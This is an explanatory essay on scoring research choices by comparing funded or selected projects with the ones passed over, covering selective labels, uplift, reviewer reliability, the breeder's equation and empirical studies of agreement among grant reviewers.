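# Scoring research taste by comparing pursued projects with the ones that were passed over

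## What it means to score a choice of research projects

Research taste is the ability to judge which problems, projects or experiments are worth pursuing before anyone knows their results. A doctoral student needs it to pick a thesis topic, and a funding agency needs it to choose among grant proposals. *rTaste* (Kanke, 2026), a study of AI systems that propose their own experiments, takes the idea from the mathematician Richard Hamming, who wrote about it in 1986. Interest in measuring research taste has grown because AI agents (programs that carry out long tasks by themselves) now write much of the code and run many of the experiments at the leading AI companies. As far as outsiders can tell, people there still decide what to research. A company would want some way to score the agents' choices before handing over that decision too.

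Suppose a funder received 100 proposals five years ago and had money for 20. A panel scored the proposals, and the funder backed the 20 with the best scores. Looking back today, the funder finds that 12 of those projects led to work that specialists think well of, while eight came to little. Funding about a fifth of proposals is ordinary. The US National Institutes of Health (NIH) funded 17.4% of 39,337 applications for its standard project grant in 2007 and 2008 (Lindner and Nakamura, 2015, *Examining the Predictive Validity of NIH Peer Review Scores*).

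Twelve successes among 20 funded projects don't show whether the panel chose well, because that depends on how many of the 100 proposals would have turned out well. If 60 would have, a lottery would have picked 12 good ones on average, and the panel added nothing. If only 15 would have, a lottery would have picked three on average, and the panel found 12 of the 15. If 80 would have, a lottery would have picked 16 on average, so the panel did worse than chance.

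The funder lacks knowledge of the 80 passed-over projects, which were real candidates at the time of the choice that the selector did not pick. The selector is whoever makes the choice, whether a researcher, a review panel, a funder or an AI agent. Writers use the word "taste" differently. Clancy, in *Can taste beat peer review?*, uses it only for individual editors and programme managers who may overrule reviewers' pooled scores. Jaffe and Sherburn (2026), in *TasteVal*, a test of AI models as researchers, use it more broadly, to cover designing experiments and interpreting their results as well as picking problems. Researchers do some of this work after results start to come in, so scoring a choice requires the narrower sense of taste, in which the results are still unknown.

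That condition also means the funder should have kept a selection record, a dated list of all the candidates with the scores, ranks, forecasts and decision for each. Kanke's study is a clean small-scale example. Before any experiments ran, each AI agent proposed five cheap ones, estimated the probability that each would pass a preset threshold, and ranked them. Most funders keep scores and decisions but no forecasts.

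The forecasts matter because luck affects every outcome. *Sensitivity to Subjective Expected Utility Maximization* (2026), a paper on how to assess decision-makers, distinguishes good outcomes from good decisions. A funding panel may be right to back a project that it expects to fail. If the panel recorded a one-in-ten chance of success, the failure is only weak evidence against its judgment. Without that forecast, a later critic would know only that the project failed. A better test is whether about a tenth of all the projects given those odds succeed.

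### The empty half of the table

The funder's position fits in a small table. Its rows divide the proposals by quality and its columns by what the funder decided.

| | Selected | Passed over |
|---|---|---|
| Good | 12 | ? |
| Not good | 8 | ? |
| Total | 20 | 80 |

Two kinds of error are possible: backing a poor project, which lands in the lower left cell, and passing over a good one, which lands in the upper right. Only backing a poor project leaves a trace in the funder's files. It is also the only error that brings a funding official any penalty, according to Good Science Project's *Why Science Funders Should Try to Learn from Past Experience*, a newsletter essay which argues that science loses a great deal when funders decline good proposals. (The essay suggests compiling an "anti-portfolio", a list of notable successes that a funder had the chance to back and turned down.)

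The missing outcomes of passed-over projects are an example of what statisticians call the selective labels problem. Lakkaraju, Kleinberg and colleagues coined the name in *The Selective Labels Problem* (2017) for cases where the decisions being assessed determine which outcomes are recorded. In their bail example, a court learns whether a defendant would skip the hearing only if the judge releases that defendant, so this outcome is missing for defendants kept in jail.

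D'Amour (2025), in *Advancing evaluation of AI systems when humans make the decisions*, describes the same difficulty from his time advising a small-loans company that wanted to know whether software could replace its loan officers. He could use repayment data to check the software's decision when it would have refused a loan that an officer had made, but no such data existed when it would have made a loan that an officer had refused. Similarly, a funder can easily test a candidate replacement for its panel on the projects the replacement would have dropped, but has no data on the ones it would have added.

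The missing outcomes of rejected projects create more uncertainty the more two selectors disagree. Suppose a panel funded 20 projects and 12 turned out well. A rival panel would have funded 14 of the same projects, ten of which turned out well, plus six that the first panel rejected. The rival's total would be between ten, if all six additions failed, and 16, if all six succeeded. The rival may therefore be better or worse than the original panel, and further study of the funded projects can't settle which. D'Amour, explaining a method by Ben-Michael and colleagues, shows that this uncertainty is proportional to the share of cases that the existing selector refused and the new one would accept. If the rival had swapped only one project, its highest and lowest possible totals would differ by one.

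An analyst can estimate how rejected proposals would have done from the results of funded proposals with similar scores, but this works only if the panel acted solely on what it wrote down. Panels also know things they don't record, such as that a laboratory's key scientist is about to leave, and D'Amour explains that such "intangibles" are enough to bias the estimate. If this knowledge was useful, the rejected proposals were worse than the funded ones with similar scores, and the analyst will underrate the panel.

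### Level and uplift

In D'Amour's lending example, a refused application needs no follow-up, because without a loan there is nothing to repay. But a rejected research project can still have an outcome, since some of the 80 rejected applicants will have found money elsewhere or done the work in their spare time. Scoring the choice therefore requires separating two quantities that "good" could refer to.

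A project's level is how good its results are, and its uplift is how much better they are because the selector backed it. *Comparing Targeting Strategies for Maximizing Social Welfare with Limited Resources* (2024), a paper on how to allocate scarce help, sets out the standard notation, in which Y(1) is the outcome with the treatment, Y(0) is the outcome without it, and the effect is Y(1) − Y(0). Here the treatment is the grant, so a funded project's level is Y(1) and its uplift is the effect.

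Suppose a famous laboratory's proposal would produce results worth 90 points with the grant and 85 without it, because three other funders would step in. An unknown researcher's proposal would produce results worth 60 points with the grant and 10 without it. A selector who compares only the results with the grant would choose the famous laboratory, and the grant would add 5 points. Funding the unknown researcher would add 50.

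A funder should therefore want uplift. For a researcher picking the next experiment, or an AI agent ranking its own ideas, the level and the uplift are usually nearly equal, because if they don't run the experiment, usually nobody does, and Y(0) is close to zero. The exception is an experiment so obvious that another group will publish it within months, where the level may be high even though the uplift is small.

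A large experiment outside research suggests that confusing the two can matter in practice. *Machine Learning Who to Nudge* (Athey, Keleher and Spiess, 2023) analyses a trial that randomly assigned more than 53,000 City University of New York students to receive or not receive text and email reminders to renew their financial aid applications. In the first year, the reminders raised the share who filed on time from 37% to 43%. The paper then compares ways to choose whom to remind if the university could reach only some students. Choosing those least likely to file, who seemed to need reminders most, did very badly. Choosing those most likely to file did fairly well, and putting students with middling chances first did best.

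A project's predicted outcome may be a fair guide to uplift or a terrible one, and it is hard to know which without an experiment. *Causal Decision Making and Causal Effect Estimation Are Not the Same* (2021) defends using the predicted outcome as a stand-in for uplift under certain conditions, chiefly when the features that predict a good outcome also predict a large effect. Research grants may not meet this condition among the strongest applicants, who are likely to have the most alternatives.

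Uplift also makes the missing data worse. The funder sees the outcomes of the 20 funded projects only with its grant. With some investigation, it can see the outcomes of the 80 others, but only without its grant. It therefore never sees both outcomes for the same proposal. Athey and colleagues could get around this because reminders went to students at random, so the average difference between the two groups measured the effect, but funders rarely award grants at random.

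### Reliability and predictive validity

Outcomes take years, and half of them never arrive, so most research on selectors has measured whether assessors agree with each other, which can be checked at once. Reliability is how far independent assessors, or one assessor on two occasions, give the same candidate the same score. *Why do reviewers disagree?* (Hesselberg, Ulleberg and colleagues, 2026) compares it to taking someone's temperature twice within a few moments. The thermometer is usable if the readings differ by 0.3 °C but not if they differ by 3 °C, however good the reason for the variation.

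The usual measure of reviewers' reliability is the intraclass correlation. Scores in a review round vary because the proposals differ and because the reviewers do (some are harsh, some belong to a rival school, some are tired). The intraclass correlation is the share of the total variance in scores that comes from the proposals. Liljequist, Elfving and Skavberg Roaldsen (2019), in *Intraclass correlation*, write it as the variance of interest divided by the variance of interest plus the unwanted variance. If true differences between proposals contribute 0.4 units of variance and everything else contributes 0.6, the intraclass correlation is 0.4. It is also the expected correlation between two reviewers' scores for the same document, as *Inter-rater reliability and convergent validity of F1000Prime peer review* (2014), a study of scientists' ratings of published papers, explains. A common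 convention treats 0.75 as good. Averaging several reviewers' scores improves reliability because their errors partly cancel. With three reviewers at 0.4 each, the average score has a reliability of about 0.67.

The intraclass correlation depends on the proposals as well as on the reviewers. If all 100 proposals deserve between 5 and 5.5 on a seven-point scale, even careful reviewers will get a low correlation, because the proposals hardly differ. There are also different versions of it. Liljequist and colleagues separate consistency, where a reviewer who always marks one point lower does no harm because the order of the proposals stays the same, from absolute agreement, where that reviewer's severity counts as error. Absolute agreement is the version that matters for a funder whose reviewers each read a different handful of proposals, because a harsh reviewer can cause every proposal they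 read to be rejected.

Reviewers can agree closely without having good taste. If they all favour famous names, for example, their scores will be reliable but may predict nothing. Hesselberg and colleagues make a related point, that some disagreement is healthy and that very close agreement can be a sign that reviewers are too alike to catch each other's mistakes. Low reliability does limit how well scores can predict results, because scores that mostly reflect who happened to read a proposal can't track its results closely.

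Bartoš and Martinková (2022), in *Assessing quality of selection procedures*, use this limit to estimate the empty cells. They define "good" as belonging to the best 20 of the 100 proposals, so the funder selects as many proposals as there are good ones. The number of good proposals the panel funded then determines the whole table. If it was 12, the panel wrongly funded eight, wrongly declined eight and rightly declined 72. Bartoš and Martinková estimate this number from the reliability of the scores and the share of proposals funded, without using outcomes. The method assumes that the reviewers' scores, apart from random error, measure the right thing. If they don't, the panel made more errors than the method estimates.

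Scores measure the right thing if they have predictive validity, which is the correlation between the scores given before a project and its measured outcome. Lindner and Nakamura point out that a proper test needs outcomes for all the candidates, or for a random sample across the full range of scores. It also needs an accepted measure of success, and the usual one, citations, is doubtful, since scientists often cite a paper because it supports their case. Funders seldom have either. When they check only the proposals they funded, the correlation weakens because only the top scorers are included, a problem called range restriction. Lindner and Nakamura illustrate it with a screening test for trainee pilots by the psychologist Thorndike. The scores correlated with success in training at 0.64. Among the 13% with the best scores, the correlation was only 0.18, because the data no longer included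 the people the test would have screened out, not because the test was any worse.

### Filling the empty cells

Researchers have tried five ways of getting at the missing outcomes, or of managing without them.

- Score against result within the funded set: an analyst checks whether the better-scored of the 20 funded projects did better, which needs only data the funder already holds but leaves the passed-over column empty.
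- Follow the rejected: someone traces what became of the 80 declined projects and their applicants, often concentrating on those just below the funding line and comparing them with those just above it.
- Review twice: a second panel judges the same 100 proposals without knowing what the first one decided, and the overlap between the two lists shows how much of the choice depended on who was in the room.
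- Draw lots: the funder picks at random among proposals that reviewers consider good enough or cannot tell apart, so that winners and losers differ only by chance and the difference in their results measures uplift.
- Run everything: the selector ranks all the candidates and then someone carries out every one of them, including those ranked last, which is affordable when a project is an experiment of at most 45 minutes on one graphics processor, as in Kanke's study, and hardly ever when it is a five-year grant.

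## How much a selection gains over chance, and how the gain is calculated

Anyone who manages to fill in the missing outcomes will compare the chosen projects with the passed-over ones, and should know beforehand how large a difference to expect. Animal breeders and personnel psychologists worked this out decades ago, because both choose the top share of a pool using an imperfect score. Their formula multiplies three numbers:

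gain = validity × selection intensity × standard deviation of outcomes

The gain is how much better the selected candidates do, on average, than an equal number picked at random. Predictive validity is the correlation between the candidates' scores and their outcomes. Selection intensity is how far the selected candidates' average score lies above the pool's average, in standard deviations of the scores. The standard deviation of outcomes measures how much the candidates differ in what they would produce, so the gain is zero if they would all produce the same.

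### Deriving the formula

To calculate the gain, the panel's scores for the 100 proposals are first rescaled to have an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. The straight line that best predicts a proposal's outcome from its score then has a slope equal to the validity times the standard deviation of outcomes, by the definition of a correlation. If the validity is 0.3 and outcomes have a standard deviation of 10 points, a proposal should do 3 points better than average for each standard deviation its score is above average. The 20 funded proposals should therefore beat the pool's average by 3 points times their average score. This is also the gain over chance, because a random pick has an average score of about 0 and no expected advantage.

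The funder can get the average score of the proposals it funded from its selection record. If scores follow a normal distribution (the bell curve) and the funder takes proposals strictly from the top, it can calculate that average from the share funded alone. The intensity, which is the average in standard deviations above the mean of all proposals, equals the height of the bell curve at the cut-off divided by the share funded. For the top 20%, the cut-off is 0.84 standard deviations above the mean and the curve's height there is 0.28, so the intensity is 0.28 / 0.2 = 1.40. It is 0.80 for the top half and 1.75 for the top 10%.

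A panel with a validity of 0.3 that funds the top 20% gains 0.3 × 1.40 = 0.42 standard deviations over chance. An outcome that far above average beats about 66% of the pool. With perfect foresight, the panel would have gained 1.40 standard deviations, so validity is also the share of the possible gain that a selector achieves, here 30%.

Breeders call the formula the breeder's equation. *Genetic parameters and genomic prediction accuracy for piling behaviour*, a study of laying hens that crowd into heaps, uses it to forecast the effect of breeding only from the 10% of birds with the lowest predicted tendency to pile. *Strengthening Public Breeding Pipelines by Emphasizing Quantitative Genetics Principles* divides the gain by the number of years each round of breeding takes. Breeders can raise this yearly gain by testing each plant more thoroughly, choosing fewer plants from more candidates,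 or shortening the cycle. A research funder could do much the same by using more reviewers, attracting more applicants or making decisions faster.

Personnel psychologists wanted to express the gain in money. *Utility Analysis*, a 2001 review of their methods by Cabrera and Raju, traces the formula to Brogden in 1949 and explains that Cronbach and Gleser later subtracted the cost of testing every applicant. The net gain is the number selected times the gain per selection, minus the number of applicants times the cost of assessing each. For the funder, 20 projects at 0.42 standard deviations each give a total gain of 8.4 standard deviations before costs. If one standard deviation of outcome is worth $100,000, that gain is worth $840,000, so reviewing the 100 applications pays only if it costs less than $8,400 per application, including the reviewers' time.

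The same subtraction can compare two selectors, using the differences in their validities and costs. If software scored proposals with a validity of 0.2 at almost no cost, the panel's extra 0.1 would be worth $280,000, or $2,800 per application. A panel that cost more than that would be worse value than the software, even though it made better choices.

The spread of outcomes can matter more than the validity of the scores. In Cabrera and Raju's example of an employer hiring 40% of applicants, a test with a validity of 0.25 adds 7,243 in value per hire when the standard deviation of performance is 30,000. A test with a validity of 0.65 adds only 3,139 when the standard deviation is 5,000. The difficult part is estimating the standard deviation. One method asks supervisors for the money value of a worker at the 15th, 50th and 85th percentiles, which are about one standard deviation apart.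 Cabrera and Raju report that supervisors often give very different values for the same percentile. Specialists pricing a research project would probably disagree at least as much.

### What the formula assumes

The derivation assumes that the expected outcome rises in a straight line with the score, so it fails if, for example, scores separate bad proposals from decent ones but not decent from excellent. The assumption holds if scores and outcomes are jointly normal, as Cerón‐Rojas and Crossa (2022) explain for breeding in *The statistical theory of linear selection indices from phenotypic to genomic selection*, but research outcomes are often far from normal.

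The intensity of 1.40 also assumes a large pool and strict selection from the top. An AI agent that picks one experiment out of five also selects 20%, but the best of five normally distributed scores averages only 1.16 standard deviations above the mean. Funders don't always select strictly from the top. Lindner and Nakamura found that the NIH's institutes funded about 15% of their projects "out of order", ahead of applications with better scores. When this happens, the funder should use the actual average score of the funded projects instead of 1.40.

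Finally, the formula needs a single outcome scale that applies to both a vaccine trial and a mathematical proof. If the funder wants uplift, the scale has to measure uplift, and the validity has to be the correlation between scores and uplift.

### How disagreement limits validity

A reviewer's score is partly the average that an unlimited number of reviewers would give the proposal (its error-free score) and partly an error that depends on who happened to read it. The lower the reliability, the more these errors widen the spread of the scores without telling the funder anything about outcomes, and this dilutes the correlation:

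validity = (correlation of the error-free score with the outcome) × √reliability

No correlation exceeds 1, so validity can't exceed the square root of reliability. Breeders use the same rule. *Genotype-by-Environment Interactions and Response to Selection for Milk Production Traits*, a study of dairy sheep, takes the accuracy of choosing a ram as the square root of the reliability of its estimated genetic merit. A grant reviewer with a reliability of 0.2, near the bottom of the range that Hesselberg and colleagues estimate for single reviews at four funders, can have a validity of at most 0.45.

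Averaging several reviewers raises the ceiling. The Spearman-Brown formula, which Spearman and Brown published separately in 1910, gives the reliability of an average of k reviewers who each have reliability R:

reliability of the average = kR / (1 + (k − 1)R)

For three reviewers at 0.2 this is 0.6 / 1.4 = 0.43, and the ceiling on validity rises to 0.65.

| Reviewers averaged | Reliability | Highest possible validity | Highest possible gain, top 20% funded (standard deviations) |
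|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.20 | 0.45 | 0.63 |
| 3 | 0.43 | 0.65 | 0.92 |
| 5 | 0.56 | 0.75 | 1.04 |
| 10 | 0.71 | 0.85 | 1.18 |

These are upper limits, and a real panel may fall well below them. Suppose three such reviewers have an actual validity of 0.3. Dividing by 0.65 gives 0.46, the correlation their opinion would have with outcomes if it were free of random error. Raising the panel to ten reviewers would increase the validity to about 0.39 and the gain from 0.42 to 0.54 standard deviations. Adding more reviewers of the same kind could never raise the validity above 0.46, because the reviewers share the remaining error.

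*k-Rater Reliability* (2022), a paper on collecting human judgments as data, cites evidence from as early as 1927 that the Spearman-Brown formula predicts real results accurately, and compares using it to working out how many people to poll for a given margin of error. But the formula assumes that the added reviewers are interchangeable with the existing ones. *Does Capability Transfer to Subjective Behavior -- and Would Our Instruments Tell Us?* (2026) applies it to a panel of five AI judges from different companies, and treats the result as an upper bound because the judges are not interchangeable. *The Spearman-Brown Formula and Reliabilities of Random Test Forms* (2023) proves that, for one family of reliability measures, the formula holds approximately for very long tests made of randomly chosen questions. It warns that this doesn't obviously carry over to short tests, and a panel of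 three reviewers is a very short test.

Comparisons between panels can mislead if they ignore panel size. In *Agreement With Humans Is Not a Property of the Judge* (2026), five crowd workers who rated coherence had a higher ceiling than three experts, 0.911 against 0.890, but only because there were more of them. With three raters in each panel, the experts had the higher ceiling, 0.890 against 0.863.

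A funder may also want a precise score for one proposal, which takes many more reviewers than ranking a varied pool does. *Sample Size and Precision in NIH Peer Review* (2008) uses the usual survey formula for the number of reviewers needed, (1.96 × standard deviation / margin of error)². If reviewers' scores for the same proposal have a standard deviation of one point, estimating the average to within half a point takes 16 reviewers, and estimating it to within a tenth of a point takes 385. No funder can assign that many reviewers to a proposal, so tiny differences in average score near a funding line mean very little.

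### Testing validity on the funded projects alone

Suppose the panel's validity really is 0.3 and an analyst wants to confirm it. With outcomes for proposals from across the whole pool, the number of projects needed is

n = ((1.96 + 0.84) / artanh(r))² + 3

where r is the correlation and artanh is the inverse hyperbolic tangent, a function that for small correlations is almost the same as r itself. The 1.96 limits false alarms to 5%, and the 0.84 gives the analyst an 80% chance of detecting a real correlation. For r = 0.3 the answer is 85 projects.

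But the analyst usually has only the funded projects, and range restriction weakens the correlation among them. If u is the standard deviation of the scores among funded projects, divided by their standard deviation in the whole pool, the correlation among the funded is

r′ = ru / √(1 − r² + r²u²)

For a normal distribution cut at the top 20%, u is 0.47. A true correlation of 0.3 then falls to about 0.145, and detecting it takes about 370 funded projects, or 19 rounds at 20 grants a round. The number of projects needed is roughly proportional to the inverse square of the correlation, so halving the correlation quadruples the number.

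An analyst can invert the formula to correct an observed correlation of 0.145 to 0.3. This corrects the average bias but can't restore the missing information. With 100 funded projects, the 95% confidence interval runs from −0.05 to 0.33 before the correction and from −0.11 to 0.60 after it, so the panel might be worse than a lottery or better than almost any panel on record.

The formula also assumes that the funder selected on the score alone and that outcomes vary equally at every score. When these assumptions fail, the correlation may drop further than the formula predicts. For Thorndike's trainee pilots, the correlation was 0.64 before selection. The formula predicts 0.34 among the top 13%, but the actual figure was 0.18. A plausible reason is that the outcome was whether a trainee completed the course, and when nearly everyone does, little variation is left to predict. Range restriction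 affects reliability too. *An experimental study of simulated grant peer review* points out that several earlier studies of reviewer agreement used only a narrow band of applications, such as the top 18%.

### When one project holds all the value

In the normal model, every project contributes something, and each outcome gives the analyst a little information about the panel. Research may be closer to the opposite extreme, in which a few projects produce nearly all the value. Suppose each round has 100 proposals, one of which holds all the value, and the funder backs 20. A lottery would fund the valuable proposal in 20% of rounds. A talented selector who funded it in 40% would double the programme's expected value.

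The number of rounds needed to tell this selector from a lottery comes from the standard formula for comparing a proportion with a known one:

n = (1.96 × √(0.2 × 0.8) + 0.84 × √(0.4 × 0.6))² / (0.4 − 0.2)²

The funder would need about 36 rounds (41 by an exact binomial calculation) to find out whether the selector has any skill. At one round a year, that would take a whole career, even if the funder learned each year who held the prize.

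The normal model shows how much of the difficulty of detecting a selector's skill comes from the rarity of success. In that model, a selector with a 40% chance of catching the best proposal in 100 has a validity of about 0.235. An analyst who knew the outcome of every proposal in the pool could detect that with about 140 proposals, less than two rounds. In the single-prize case, detection takes 36 rounds, or 3,600 proposals, because the other 99 outcomes in each round are all zero and carry no information about the selector.

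Funders can reduce the problem by scoring an outcome less rare than the one they ultimately want, such as whether specialists later judged the project sound. They then have to assume that selectors who are good at finding sound projects are also good at finding exceptional ones. The formula also works better on the logarithm of a lopsided outcome, such as citations, but it then gives the gain in log citations. A selector could do well on that measure and still miss the project that mattered most.

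### Why a famous hit proves little

Suppose a critic thinks a selector is equally likely to have the doubled odds or to pick at random. Catching this year's prize raises the probability that the selector has skill only from 50% to 67%, and missing it lowers the probability to 43%. People also hear mostly about the selectors who succeeded. If 100 funders each ran lotteries for five rounds, about six would catch the prize three or more times by luck alone, and each of those six could present its record as evidence of good judgment.

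People give such results too much weight even when they know the odds. Baron and Hershey (1988), in *Outcome bias in decision evaluation*, gave 20 students descriptions of medical decisions. In one, a physician decides to perform a heart operation on a 55-year-old man. The operation would relieve his pain and add five years to his life expectancy, but it kills 8% of patients. The students rated the decision on a scale from −3 to 3. The average rating was 0.85 if the operation succeeded and −0.05 if the man died, although the physician knew the same things in both cases. This is outcome bias, the tendency to judge a decision by its outcome even when the outcome adds no information about the decision.

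In experiments with monetary gambles, Baron and Hershey found that people rated the thinking behind a choice as worse when the option not chosen turned out well. A funder that declined a project that later won a Nobel Prize will look foolish for the same reason, even if the proposal was unconvincing at the time.

Aiyer, Kam and colleagues (2023), in *Outcomes Affect Evaluations of Decision Quality*, repeated the heart-operation experiment with 692 people, each of whom read only one version. Ratings of the successful and failed operations differed by 0.77 to 1.1 standard deviations. Even among people who said that outcomes shouldn't count, the gap was 0.64.

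Outcomes are sometimes fair evidence, though. Baron and Hershey accept them when the decision-maker knew things the judge doesn't, since a bad result then suggests that the private information was bad too. They also accept them in a series of similar decisions, where the decision-maker can learn the real odds from the results. A funder's rounds form such a series, so a tally over many rounds can be good evidence about a selector when the result of any one grant is not.

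### Hit rate and regret

One such tally is the hit rate, the share of selected projects that turned out well under a definition fixed in advance. The expected hit rate of a random pick is the share of good projects in the whole pool. The panel whose 20 picks included 12 successes, from a pool with 15 good proposals in 100, had a hit rate of 60%, four times the 15% expected by chance.

If "good" means the best 20 of the 100, the normal model links the hit rate to validity. A panel with a validity of 0.3 would fund between six and seven of the best 20 on average, a hit rate of 33%, compared with 20% for a lottery. Funding 12 of them would require a validity of about 0.75. By the square-root rule, the panel would then need a reliability of at least 0.56, or about five reviewers with a reliability of 0.2 each, even if their shared opinion predicted outcomes perfectly. A funder with a few reviewers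 per proposal should probably not expect to reach that hit rate.

The hit rate is a poor measure when there are fewer good projects than grants. If only one of 100 proposals is good and 20 receive grants, even a perfect selector has a hit rate of only 5%. In that case, the share of good projects that the selector funded is more useful.

Hit rates also ignore how good each hit was, but regret takes this into account. Regret is the outcome of the best available choice, as seen afterwards, minus the outcome of the choice made. For the funder, it is the total value of the best 20 projects minus the total value of the 20 it backed. In the normal model, a panel with a validity of 0.3 gains 0.42 standard deviations per project out of a possible 1.40, so its regret is 0.98 per project. An AI agent with the same validity that picks one experiment out of five gains 0.35 and has a regret of 0.81. Some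 regret is unavoidable because nobody can predict research perfectly, so a selector's regret is hard to interpret without comparing it to that of a lottery or a rival selector choosing from the same pool.

Following up a random sample of the passed-over projects is enough to estimate the gain and the share of good projects in the pool. Regret is harder to estimate because it depends on the best of the projects the funder turned down. If the funder follows up 20 of its 80 rejected proposals at random, it has a one-in-four chance of finding the best one.

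## How far reviewers of the same grant proposal agree

The most direct way to measure reviewers' reliability is to have new reviewers score proposals that others have already scored. Stephen Cole, Jonathan Cole and Gary Simon did this in *Chance and consensus in peer review* (1981). They took 150 proposals that the US National Science Foundation (NSF) had already decided on, half of them successful, and sent them to new reviewers. The new scores would have reversed about a quarter of the decisions, compared with half for coin tosses.

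In 1991 the psychologist Domenic Cicchetti published single-reviewer intraclass correlations of 0.18 to 0.37 for 150 NSF proposals, apparently the same ones that Cole and colleagues studied. Erosheva, Martinková and Lee calculate in *When zero may not be zero* (2021) that the average of the four or so reviews each proposal received had a reliability of 0.48 to 0.68. Under the normal model, if a funder backs half its proposals, a second set of equally reliable reviews would reverse 26% to 34% of its decisions, which is close to what Cole and colleagues found.

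A single reviewer for the Austrian Science Fund had a reliability of 0.26, in the middle of the NSF's single-reviewer range of 0.18 to 0.37. The figures usually cited for the Austrian fund, 0.38 to 0.55 across six research areas, come from 23,414 ratings and describe averaged ratings. *Individual versus general structured feedback to improve agreement in grant peer review* (Hesselberg, Fostervold and colleagues, 2021) compares them with the NSF range as though both described averages, which makes the Austrian reviewers look far more consistent.

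In *Low agreement among reviewers evaluating the same NIH grant applications*, Pier, Brauer and colleagues (2018) had 43 reviewers assess 25 applications using the NIH's procedures and found no agreement in either the scores or the written critiques. Reviewers also gave different scores for the same number of strengths and weaknesses.

For *How many reviewers are required to obtain reliable evaluations of NIH R01 grant proposals?* (2019), Forscher, Cox and colleagues had 412 scientists each review three of 48 NIH proposals, so every proposal had about 26 reviews. The average of three reviewers had a reliability of 0.2, and it would take 12 reviewers to reach 0.5. For a proposal's significance, the criterion closest to research taste, reaching 0.5 would take about 20. Reviewers agreed most about the applicant. Forscher and colleagues suspect that reviewers were counting past grants and prestigious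 publications, which gives consistent scores whether or not those counts predict anything.

### Four Norwegian funders

Hesselberg and colleagues published by far the largest of these studies in September 2026. It covers 134,991 reviews that 6,014 reviewers wrote between 2013 and 2024, on 28,573 applications to the Research Council of Norway, the Norwegian Cancer Society, the Kavli Trust and the Foundation Dam, a health charity. *Registered report protocol* (2025) set out the predictions and methods a year earlier, before the team ran any statistical analysis. After dropping incomplete records and applications with fewer than two comparable reviews, the team had 89,284 reviews to analyse.

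The study measures disagreement as the distance between a reviewer's score and the average score for that application. If three reviewers give 4, 5 and 6, the distances are 1, 0 and 1, which average 0.67. The average distance across all the reviews was 0.57 points on a seven-point scale.

A regression then relates this distance to features of the reviewers, the application and the review process. Each application has several reviewers and many reviewers read dozens of applications, so neither group nests inside the other. The model therefore gives every application, reviewer, programme and funder its own adjustment. Otherwise one erratic reviewer who happened to read many humanities proposals could make the field look contentious.

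| Feature | Change in average distance (points) | Share of the 0.57 average | Predicted? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Outside subject experts as reviewers | +0.088 | 15% | No, the opposite |
| Humanities instead of mathematics and natural sciences | +0.072 | 13% | No, the opposite |
| Ten years later | −0.07 | 12% | No, they expected no trend |
| In-depth review | −0.032 | 6% | Yes |
| Wider range of grant sizes in the programme (one standard deviation) | −0.013 | 2% | Yes |
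| Reviewers all of one gender instead of evenly mixed | −0.011 | 2% | Yes |
| Wider range of reviewer ages (one standard deviation) | +0.007 | 1% | Yes |

The size of the grant and the share of young reviewers made no detectable difference. Of the 15 predictions, four held, seven produced no significant result and four went in the opposite direction. Even the largest effect is less than a tenth of a point, so if a funder acted on every row of the table, most of the disagreement among its reviewers would remain.

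The model also splits the variation in disagreement by source. Stable differences between reviewers account for only 3.1% of it, differences between applications for 24.1%, and the particular pairing of reviewer and application for 55.2%. The funder's share is 17.0%, but falls to 0.5% without the Kavli Trust, which had only 12 reviewers. When Hesselberg and colleagues rescaled each reviewer's scores to correct for harshness and leniency, the average distance fell by about 0.009 points, or 1.5%.

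Reviewers' harshness may matter more outside the Norwegian data. *NIH peer review percentile scores are poorly predictive of grant productivity* cites a statistical model of 18,959 NIH applications in which reviewer bias influenced as many as a quarter of funding decisions. The Norwegian data are observational. The funders matched reviewers to applications by expertise, so the experts may disagree more because they receive the hardest proposals. The Research Council supplied 84% of the reviews analysed, including nearly all those outside medicine, so the result for the humanities may reflect how its humanities panels work.

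A single review at these funders had a reliability of 0.18 to 0.29, and the average of an application's three to five reviews had a reliability of 0.50 to 0.65. Suppose the average scores at the funder with 100 proposals and 20 grants had a reliability of 0.50. If a second, equally large set of reviewers scored the same proposals, the two lists of winners would share about nine proposals, compared with about four if both lists were drawn by lottery.

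### Why the estimates differ

| Proposals | Part of the range covered | Reliability of one reviewer | Reliability of the average (number of reviewers) |
|---|---|---|---|
| NSF, 150 | All | 0.18–0.37 | 0.48–0.68 (about 4) |
| Austrian Science Fund, 8,329 | All | 0.26 | 0.50 (about 3) |
| Four Norwegian funders, 24,690 | All | 0.18–0.29 | 0.50–0.65 (3 to 5) |
| NIH, 2,076 | All | 0.34 | 0.61 (3) |
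| American Institute of Biological Sciences, 72 | All | 0.37 | 0.64 (3) |
| Australian Research Council, 2,331 | Top 78% | 0.15–0.17 | 0.44–0.46 (about 4) |
| NIH, 48 (Forscher and colleagues) | Later funded, half of them declined at first | 0.08 | 0.20 (3) |
| NIH, 25 (Pier and colleagues, 2018) | Later funded | 0 | 0 (3) |

The lowest agreement figures come from studies that used only strong proposals. The NIH publishes information only about applications it has funded, so researchers looking for proposals to re-review have to start with those. The restricted range of quality lowers the intraclass correlation.

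Erosheva and colleagues analysed scores for a random sample of 2,076 NIH applications from the full range of quality, and for 72 applications to a programme for which the American Institute of Biological Sciences ran the reviews. The reliability of three reviewers' scores was above 0.6 in both sets, but the estimate fell to zero in both when they dropped roughly the worst 30% of applications. They conclude that the 2018 result is not proof that peer review is arbitrary.

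Their demonstration probably overstates the effect, because they chose the strong applications using the same scores whose agreement they then measured. This narrows the spread of average scores between applications but leaves all the disagreement within each one. Under the normal model, a single-reviewer reliability of 0.34 falls to zero in a top half chosen this way, but only to about 0.24 in a top half chosen by a separate panel of three.

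The original NIH panels had already selected the 25 applications in the 2018 study. Even if all 25 had come from the top 18% of submissions, the normal model predicts a reliability of about 0.21 for a single reviewer, which is above the study's 95% confidence interval of 0 to 0.14. Range restriction therefore explains some of the gap but perhaps not all of it. Anonymity may be another cause. Forscher and colleagues, for instance, replaced the applicants' names with invented ones, which hides reputations that real reviewers might agree on.

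The estimate is exactly zero partly because the usual method returns zero whenever the proposals' average scores differ less than would be expected from reviewer disagreement alone. With two or three reviewers per proposal, this can easily happen even when the true value is above zero.

Studies also measure agreement in different ways, which can give opposite results. Among the four Norwegian funders, the Foundation Dam had the smallest average difference between reviewers' scores but also the lowest intraclass correlation, because its reviewers gave nearly every proposal a similar score. A narrow range of scores may also explain why *Peer Review Evaluation Process of Marie Curie Actions under EU's Seventh Framework* reports very high agreement among experts assessing proposals for European research fellowships, since most of those proposals scored well.

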